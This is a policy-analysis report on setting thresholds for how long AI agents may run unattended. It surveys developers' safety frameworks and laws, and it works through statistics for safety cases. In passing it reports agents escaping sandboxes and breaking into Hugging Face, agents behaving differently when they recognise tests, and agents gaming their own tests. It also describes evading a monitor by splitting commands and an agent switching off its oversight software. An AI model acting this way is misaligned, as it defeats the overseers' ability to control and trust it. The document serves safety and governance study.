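The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision that tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy became a research category, alongside autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests). OpenAI studies how capabilities in research categories could lead to harm and develops tests for them.

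OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- It is *plausible*.
- It is *measurable*.
- It is *severe*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is *net new*, so people could not already cause the same harm without advanced AI.
- It is *instantaneous or irremediable*, so the harm would come at once or nobody could repair it.

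OpenAI says the research categories do not yet meet these criteria. For long-range autonomy, measurability is an obvious obstacle, because METR's longest time horizons are so uncertain. The last criterion, which resembles the test of intervention time, may be another. An agent that needs twelve hours to do damage could seem less urgent by this criterion, since people could in principle stop it. But the extra time doesn't help if nobody notices the harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

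OpenAI's framework sets two levels for tracked capabilities, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

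Under this arrangement, the safeguards required for a High model apply from deployment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking an internal test during development, when only a Critical model would have required safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

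In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin attributes the rewrite to the break-in and to signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI appears not to have released a replacement by the end of November, but it has published guidelines and proposals that may become part of one.

### Reviews before a model gets more access

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI safety cases can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings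 unforeseen complexity. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

This requirement would apply to every frontier run, regardless of the model's earlier test scores. That is a useful precaution for a company that has underestimated its own model before.

The safety process that OpenAI described on 18 November depends more directly on scope. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from the research sandbox to employees, and another before public release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model from release.

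Before employees can use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and its monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that cheats is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to do so. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of employees' work with Codex to see how the new model would have behaved. Employees who use Codex must generally also turn on an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them.

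Public release requires further tests, including some by outside organisations for the most capable models. OpenAI also re-examines the alerts from the period of internal use, so this second review draws on evidence from real work that was not available for the first.

At the online shop, the equivalent would be to test the coding agent again before giving it a password to the live website. This is a sensible point for a threshold, because a new permission is easy to identify and the developer can withhold it until the tests are done. Outsiders can't tell from this description how badly a model would have to do to fail. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, so everyone who judges the result belongs to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

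Outside evaluators may provide a partial check. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will assess whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The evaluators will publish findings, which should make a lenient review harder to hide, but OpenAI presumably still decides whether to continue.

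### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and people become more capable. The post also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

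To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator records the probability p that it gave to the correct one. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely answers.

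Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before the proposal. The table uses the figures from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexities and probabilities follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms, and the probability is a geometric mean.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
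|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would first have to reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He expects current alignment checks to work less well as models become more aware of being tested. He also thinks rapid advances in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, could begin as soon as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

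Perplexity has the advantage that developers can measure it during pretraining, before they have built an agent around the model. Existing laws mostly rely on the computing power used in training, which misses improvements in efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity much better than computing power alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right metric.

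However, a perplexity score does not show what a model can do. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A limit just above that range could be justified as a precaution against unknown abilities, but it would not rest on evidence that a score of 0.69 is dangerous and 0.71 is safe.

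The measure also leaves out much of what makes agents capable. It covers pretraining but not later stages such as reinforcement learning, and it does not fall when a model reasons for longer. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit might therefore have given no warning while agents learned to work for hours, and OpenAI's proposal would have to rely heavily on its "other evaluations".

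Log-perplexities are also hard to compare across companies because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss (the sum in the formula, before dividing by N) of 760. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, the models' log-perplexities are 0.76 and 0.84, as large a difference as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but companies would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, so outsiders cannot check them.

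OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models' behaviour is getting harder to track as they become more capable. This is the part of the proposal most relevant to autonomy, because people will take longer to notice an unsanctioned action if a monitor can no longer tell what an agent is doing. If developers tested monitorability separately, the requirement would also apply to models whose perplexity had hardly changed.

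There is no comparable test yet for limiting AI relative to human abilities. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so it can't show how far the model's abilities exceed people's.

So far the proposal has an indicator and a general response, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. OpenAI has also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The company accepts that interpreting shared standards will require some judgement, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Neither Pachocki's essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to his plan.

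OpenAI argues for common standards partly from its own experience. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar precautions, and this put it at some competitive disadvantage. The pause came after an incident, not because a model had reached a threshold set in advance. A shared threshold could reduce the disadvantage of pausing, but only if the other companies also had to stop.

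Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier AI development a few hours before OpenAI's post. In an earlier essay, he had called for common safety standards and for limits on the rate of unchecked progress. A limit on the rate would give people more time to adapt at every stage, unlike a capability threshold, which doesn't slow developers until they reach it.

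### Task length and sabotage

Anthropic once had a threshold that looked more like a measure of duration. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to adopt as its models improve, included a checkpoint for models that could autonomously do a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours. By the time a model reached this checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, a stricter standard for protecting its models from theft. It would also begin testing whether models could automate AI research.

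The checkpoint's range of two to eight hours refers to how long the work would take a human, as in METR's time horizon. At METR's estimated rate of one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would take 262 days to grow from two hours to eight, so reasonable people could disagree by almost nine months about when Anthropic had reached the checkpoint. The date would also depend on the required success rate.

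The response, protecting the model from theft, had little to do with how agents run. It would not stop the shop's coding agent from misusing a password overnight. The checkpoint made more sense as an early warning.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. One of the new thresholds concerns opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and covertly. Anthropic must argue in its risk reports that such systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

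This threshold is more relevant to this report because it combines capability with scope. Two copies of the same model could fall on different sides of it if only one had access to Anthropic's training systems. The policy doesn't quantify "heavily", "extensive" or "moderate", so Anthropic has to judge for itself when a system meets the threshold. The rewritten policy also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

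Google DeepMind has also moved away from measuring autonomy directly. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for models that could obtain resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented computers. The September 2025 version instead addresses misalignment through two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second when this remains true even if a monitor reads its reasoning.

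Google DeepMind suggested automatically monitoring the model's reasoning at the first level. Both levels depend on whether a particular safeguard still works, much like OpenAI's later proposal on monitorability. They may be better guides to oversight than a general autonomy score, because a failed test shows which safeguard a developer can no longer rely on. But the developer also needs to know how to respond to the failure, and Google DeepMind was still researching what would work at the second level.

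### The European Code and California's SB 53

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Because this definition sets no minimum level of harm, it is closer to the test of whether people can still intervene than to Apollo's economic grading.

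A company that follows the Code has to define measurable risk tiers, at least one of which its model has not yet reached. It defines these tiers mainly by capabilities but may include other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave in certain ways. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. When identifying sources of risk, the company also has to consider which tools the model can use and how much human oversight it receives. The assessment therefore covers scope and granted autonomy, but the company chooses the levels.

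California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, including a model evading the control of its developer or user, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

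The monetary threshold is close to the $1.4 billion at which Apollo's Bounded loss of control begins, and at most a hundredth of OpenAI's standard for severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the California act and the European Code. The framework acknowledges that the company's definitions of catastrophic risk may differ from the legal ones.

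The word "meaningful" could be hard to apply. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers let a dangerous command through after seeing it. A court might have to decide whether someone who approves almost everything provides meaningful oversight. Its decision would affect many agents whose users have to approve each step.

Under SB 53, these definitions determine what large developers must assess and disclose. Developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it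 and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of the incidents described earlier is known to have injured anyone, so SB 53's deception clause may be more useful for early warning. California's attorney general has used "loss of control" more broadly. When the state sued OpenAI in November, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The European Code also sets reporting deadlines, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Like California's, these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took at least six months to discover its January break-in, and a deadline of this kind would not have made the company look for it sooner. A law that set a maximum time for detection would address that weakness, but regulators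 could check compliance only for incidents that were eventually discovered.

### International guidance on intervention points

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has no legal force. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the principle of human oversight, the points at which a person should intervene depend on how risky an action is and how easily people can reverse it.

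Under this principle, the shop would hold the payment agent's transfers to new accounts for the owner's approval, while the coding agent could edit its isolated copy of the website all night. The principle applies to individual actions, so the shop can treat two jobs differently even if the same model does both on the same day. The shop would still have to decide how risky a transfer must be before it needs approval.

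Other principles cover the remaining conditions for effective intervention. Least privilege limits an agent's scope, auditability preserves the records people need to investigate, and interruptibility concerns people's ability to stop the agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that the practices behind these principles vary in maturity, and that those for groups of agents are still being researched.

The consensus also lists clear, usable red lines for loss of control among the research priorities, so in mid-2026 a large group of specialists, some from leading AI companies, thought the field still had to define them. They also want better ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems, because a person who relies on such a supervisor may not notice when it fails.

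### The rules compared

| Document | Quantity measured | Level | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High or Critical | Safeguards before deployment; at Critical, also during development |
| OpenAI's stage reviews, November 2026 | Alignment, monitorability and quality of safeguards | Judged by reviewers | Pass a review before the model gets wider access |
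| OpenAI's industry proposal, November 2026 | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not yet set | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards, with monitorability first |
| Anthropic's checkpoint, October 2024 (replaced) | Length of software tasks in human working time | 2 to 8 hours | Better protection against theft; tests for automated AI research |
| Anthropic's sabotage threshold, February 2026 | Reliance on the system, its access, and its ability to act covertly | Described in words | Make the case that it will not carry out catastrophic sabotage |
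| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Ability to evade oversight | Two levels of instrumental reasoning | Monitor the model's reasoning; further measures under research |
| European Code of Practice, July 2025 | Mainly capability | Chosen by the developer | Do not proceed unless the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and damage in one incident | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Assess the risk and publish a framework |
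| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Risk and reversibility of actions | Left to the organisation | Human intervention at suitable points |

None of these documents sets a limit on how long an agent may run unattended. Anthropic's old checkpoint was measured in hours of human work, and the legal deadlines are for people to report an incident that an agent has caused. Most of the rules apply to the companies that develop models, so the shop's owner could leave either agent running for a month without breaking any of them.

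## What evidence would justify a threshold

An organisation that wants to limit how long its agents run unattended has to choose a number itself and defend it. If it chooses eight hours, it claims that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable in runs of up to eight hours but not in longer ones. The second part is hard to prove, because eight-hour runs reveal little about the ninth hour. In practice, the limit is usually the longest run that the evidence covers, which may be well short of the point where the agent becomes dangerous.

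To support the first part, the organisation has to show four things:

- *An acceptable rate of harm.* The people who would bear the loss, or someone acting for them, decide how often they could accept it.
- *A measured rate of unsanctioned actions.* Tests or records show how often this agent oversteps on this kind of work.
- *A tested intervention time.* Staff have rehearsed stopping the agent, at the hours when it will run, and timed themselves.
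- *A bound on the damage before the stop.* Something outside the agent's control, such as a spending limit, caps what it can do in that time.

Choosing an acceptable rate is a value judgement, and it is easier for a shop than for a whole society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity, on which experts disagree. Researchers cannot wait for several such disasters to measure how often they happen, so a threshold meant to prevent one has to use more common events that might lead to it, such as escapes from a sandbox.

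Published research rarely supplies the other three items. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that none reported everything needed to estimate the risk of an agent overstepping. Incident databases can't make up for the missing data. In one set of real-world cases in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), 17 involved fully autonomous agents and only one involved an agent that needed approvals, so the set doesn't support a comparison between the two kinds.

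### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without a serious unsanctioned action. If the chance of one is p in each run and the runs are independent, a clean record has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs.

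In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the exact formula to work out when an agent should no longer need approval for a type of action. They work for Pheo, which makes software for holding or blocking agents' actions. The table gives their results, with the 30,000 runs added.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
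| 149 | 2% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 25.9% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not a forecast. An agent with ten clean runs may well be excellent, but ten runs are too few to distinguish it from one that fails a quarter of the time. A single failure increases the number of runs needed. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 47,000 runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

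The unit of a failure rate matters as much as the number. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% chance of failing on each action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. The online shop's coding agent takes 5,760 actions a night, so its developer needs a failure rate per night.

Under Taneja and Weber's rule, a person must approve each action until the agent has enough clean approvals in a row, and any rejection resets the count to zero. A streak of 59 is supposed to show that the agent fails less than 5% of the time, but an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would also reach it eventually, after an average of 392 reviewed actions. A streak of 59 after many restarts is therefore much weaker evidence than 59 clean approvals at the first attempt. An evaluator can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how many actions to test and counting every failure.

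Taneja and Weber point out that the record of supervised work shows how the agent performs while a person rejects its bad actions, but the organisation wants to know how it would perform without that person. They know of no way to work this out from the approval record alone. Unsupervised runs in an isolated copy of the system would help, since the agent's mistakes there affect nobody.

### Why a clean record can mislead

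The rule of three assumes independent runs. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 300 batches of 100 agents, and the agents in each batch share tools and messages. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that they are worth is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of agents in a batch and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 runs provide as much evidence as about 2,750 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. With ρ = 1, they provide only as much as 300, and the bound is 1%. An evaluator has to see some failures to find out whether they cluster, so ρ can't be estimated from a record with no failures.

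Test runs are also less informative if the agent recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 runs are informative, and the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the runs provide no evidence of how it behaves when unobserved. Evaluators can't simply discard the recognised tests, because a model may not write down its suspicions. An agent can also behave worse when it recognises a test, as may have happened with Astra, which sometimes attacked targets it believed were simulated.

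Model updates make evidence out of date. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to the present system. A careful test of last month's model is still valid, but it may not apply to this month's. Evidence can also stop applying because the agent's surroundings change, even if the agent stays the same. In Shajari's main example, tests of a trading agent no longer apply after a market disruption, and the agent's authority shrinks until somebody has new evidence.

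In Shajari's design, the system checks an agent's authority again just before an action takes effect. Suppose the coding agent gets permission at 10 p.m. to publish a repair, and the repair is still queued at midnight when a new model takes over. The software would reject the old permission and require a new decision. Shajari has tested the design only on simulated trading. These tests show that the mechanism can work, but not that it prevents harm.

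*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists other changes that may invalidate a grant of authority, including new tools, stored memories, helper agents and a new phase of the task. For example, when an agent moves from testing code to publishing it, its mistakes can have greater consequences even if the model and its tools are identical.

Repeating all the tests after each change could be impractical. With 100 agents running around the clock, 30,000 eight-hour runs would take 100 days, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A quick check of 300 runs would probably detect a rise in the violation rate to 1%, but would have a 74% chance of missing a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

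### Combining evidence in a safety case

Since counting clean runs takes so many resources, an organisation has to combine it with other evidence. Safety-critical industries do this with safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to a given context, which matters for agents because the same model may be acceptable in a sandbox but not on a live server. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases can also inform decisions about a developer's internal use of its own models.

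Suppose the shop's owner would accept a 5% chance of a serious loss in a year of 250 nightly runs. That is about 1 in 5,000 per night. To show by the rule of three that the risk is no higher than this, the developer would need 15,000 nights without a serious loss, or 60 years of normal use.

A safety case can divide the claim into two parts, that the agent attempts a seriously harmful action on at most 1% of nights and that the barriers around it let through at most 2% of those attempts. An attempt would then get past the barriers on at most 1 night in 5,000 (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002). To support both parts, the developer needs 299 nights without an attempt and 149 successful tests of the barriers, a total of 448 tests instead of 15,000. Each bound has 95% confidence, which guarantees only 90% for the two together. Raising that to 95% takes about 550 tests.

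This saving depends on testing the barriers under the right conditions. An agent that has already decided to get around a limit may keep trying. If a barrier stops 98% of individual attempts, an agent that makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Each of the 149 tests should therefore use an agent that is trying to break the barriers and has time for many attempts.

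The two parts might also fail for the same reason. For example, a stolen administrator password could both lead the agent to overstep and let it switch off the barrier. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how a hidden common cause like this makes it wrong to multiply separate success rates. The shop's combined risk could be as high as 1% a night, 50 times the owner's limit. A good safety case states assumptions such as independence and explains why they are reasonable.

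Barriers probably deserve a larger share of testing than they usually get. Bouke also audited 22 incidents and found that in 20 of them the environment allowed the agent's out-of-scope action to take effect. Selection explains part of this result, since a failed attempt is less likely to become an incident. But the result is consistent with the cases in which OpenAI's sandbox had a flaw and Anthropic's evaluations had internet access by mistake.

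### Eight hours in an isolated repository

The shop's coding agent runs for an hour at a time, and the developer checks its work after each run. She wants to let it run for eight hours overnight. At first it will work only in its isolated repository.

Inside its isolated environment, the agent can destroy at most one night's work, so the case for the longer run depends mainly on scope. The developer has to show that the isolation holds for eight hours. A one-hour test would not be enough, because OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find its way out of a sandbox. She could ask a security firm to give a strong model a full day to try to escape. If it gets out, the coding agent should not run unattended, even for an hour, until somebody has fixed the flaw, because the developer no longer knows what the agent can reach.

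If the isolation holds, the next constraint is her time. Suppose an hour of the agent's work takes her 20 minutes to review, and she has two hours each morning. She can then review six hours of work, so that is the limit. Better automatic tests might reduce the review to 15 minutes per hour of work, which would allow the full eight hours. She should also ask a colleague to plant some faults in the code. If she misses many of them, the agent is producing more than she can properly check, and she should lower the limit.

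These overnight runs also provide evidence for later decisions. The developer can put a fake password that opens nothing in the repository, record any attempt to use it, and assign the agent some repairs it can't make without exceeding its limits. If the agent never uses the password in 299 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the probability of misuse is 1% per run. With 20 copies of the repository running each night, 299 runs would take 15 nights.

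Existing one-hour runs can't replace these tests. If the risk per hour is constant, 2,400 clean one-hour runs give about the same bound on that risk as 300 clean eight-hour runs, because the total time is the same. But the short runs stop before the second hour, and may never reach the point where the harness summarises the agent's instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a chatbot whose behaviour got worse within a session, so the developer has to test the assumption that the risk is constant.

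### Eight hours with production credentials

The developer next wants to give the agent credentials for the live website so it can publish repairs overnight. Suppose those credentials would also let it delete the customer database. A drill shows that waking her, explaining the alert and cutting off the agent's access takes 40 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists a reported case in which an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

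The possible consequences of the agent's actions now determine how much autonomy it can safely have, and no practical time limit would help. An agent that can delete the database in nine seconds can do so in a one-hour run as easily as in an eight-hour one. The developer should give it credentials that can publish code but can't delete records or read customers' details. She should also keep backups in an account the agent can't reach, and practise restoring them. A successful drill would reduce the harm from a deletion, but letting the agent read customers' details would still be unsafe, because nobody can undo a leak.

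With those permissions removed, the main remaining danger in this example is a faulty repair that charges customers the wrong amount. Suppose this costs the shop $500 an hour, and the owner counts any loss above $1,000 as serious. The fault continues until somebody notices it, even if the agent's run has ended. The shop loses at most $500 if the developer checks every hour, but it could lose $4,000 if she checks only in the morning. The threshold should therefore limit the time between checks to two hours.

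An automatic rollback could justify a higher threshold. The website would check for unusual payments and return to the previous version within 15 minutes, which would limit the loss to $125. The developer can test this by publishing deliberately faulty repairs to a copy of the site. If the rollback works in all 149 independent drills, it fails at most 2% of the time. If tests also show that the agent publishes such a fault on at most 1% of nights, the chance of a serious loss is within the owner's limit of 1 in 5,000. Any other serious risks from the agent count toward the same limit.

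| Setting | What binds | Result that would allow eight hours | Result that would lower the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated repository | Scope | A strong model fails to escape in a day | Any escape: no unattended runs |
| Isolated repository | Time for review | Review takes 15 minutes per hour of work | The developer misses planted faults |
| Live site, deletion or leaks | Consequentiality | None while the agent has the permission | The agent gains such a permission |
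| Live site, faulty repairs | Time between checks | The rollback works within 15 minutes in 149 drills | A slow or failed rollback: back to two hours |

### Objections to fixed limits

Anthropic argues that "it's too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". It expects that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather ask whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

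This is a good argument against a universal eight-hour limit, which would be too strict for some isolated repositories and far too loose for a live database. It is much weaker against thresholds in general, because a requirement to demonstrate a tested intervention time prescribes no particular form of oversight and turns Anthropic's own criterion into something an inspector can check. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that slow them down. Specific rules still make sense for a few actions that nobody can undo, because intervening afterwards would not help.

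Another objection is that people could evade a time limit by splitting a long run into short ones. How much this matters depends on what the agent keeps between runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a dangerous task whose steps an agent must complete in order. In one example, evaluators test an agent ten times on each of four steps, and it always fails. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The test results support this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

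The risk can be much higher if an agent keeps its progress after a failure than if it has to start over. Suppose a task has four steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of success at each attempt at a step and makes 100 attempts in total. Its chance of completing all four steps is about one in a million if it starts over after each failure, but 1.8% if it keeps its progress. These figures assume that the agent is no more successful in use than in tests, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge their method can't check.

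Starting every run in a fresh sandbox would therefore provide much more protection than stopping the agent every eight hours. But many jobs need notes from the previous run. The shop could require the developer to inspect those notes before the agent is allowed to keep them, and count the hours from her last inspection instead of the latest restart.

Agents can also split a single action into several commands. Taneja and Weber's software usually detects a command that downloads a program and runs it in one step. When they split this into a download followed by separate commands to run the file, the software missed all three versions, because each command looked harmless on its own. A limit on types of action therefore needs a monitor that checks the whole sequence, or a sandbox where the completed sequence can do no damage.

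Routine approval is a more serious problem, because so many proposed limits depend on a person's approval. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company Basware, argues that people who receive hundreds of recommendations in a morning will approve them without review. Anthropic's test supports this, since most people in it approved the dangerous commands that had been planted.

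Fewer approval requests would help reviewers. In an experiment by Taneja and Weber, an agent followed instructions from 53 software add-ons and triggered 170 holds or blocks. Allowing ordinary commands through would have removed 145 of them, leaving about one interruption for every two add-ons. Even then, a safety case shouldn't assume that reviewers stop every dangerous action. The organisation can occasionally plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions and use the share that reviewers catch as the estimate in its safety case.

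Waiting for evidence can also lose the shop money. Suppose holding a repair until morning costs an average of $20 in lost orders. Without the automatic rollback, making the repair overnight carries a 1% chance of a $4,000 loss, or $40 on average, so it is better to wait. With the rollback, the average loss falls to about $2, so waiting costs more than it saves. The owner could still reasonably choose to wait, because a single large loss may be harder to survive than many small ones.

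OpenAI faced a larger version of this choice after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused the affected work, restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, and then decided case by case what else could resume. It moved safety research to the more secure systems first. While its largest planned training run was on hold, it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. A threshold is less of a burden if the work that produces the missing evidence can continue. Competition adds to the burden, which is why OpenAI called for common standards.

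### Fixed limits or earned autonomy

The main alternative to a fixed limit is to give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which the agent can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without asking, but needs approval for every job it submits. The developers would want evidence that the agent can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before letting it do so unattended.

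Other proposals grant autonomy in several steps. *Soei* (2026) suggests five levels for coding agents, from proposing code to publishing it unattended. At the highest level, the organisation must be able to replay the agent's record and verify where each piece of software came from. An agent automatically loses a level if its results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. Promotion requires evidence and a person's recorded authorisation, but demotion takes effect without anyone's approval.

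Earned autonomy uses evidence better than a fixed limit does, and it gives developers a reason to collect more. But unlike a fixed limit, it relies on a record that consists mostly of routine operation, which provides little evidence about how the agent would handle rare situations or actions it has never had permission to take. For example, a thousand good repairs are not evidence that the coding agent would handle a bank password properly.

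The agent may also influence its own record. A coding agent that writes the tests for its code can pass them all and still do the job badly. Zhang and Zhang therefore let an agent's authority grow with its performance, even if the agent produced the evidence, up to a ceiling that only the user can raise. They prove that the agent's actions stay within the ceiling if an external monitor checks every action and correctly judges its possible effects, and the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. These conditions are hard to meet, and Taneja and Weber admit that an agent running on the same machine as their software could switch that software off.

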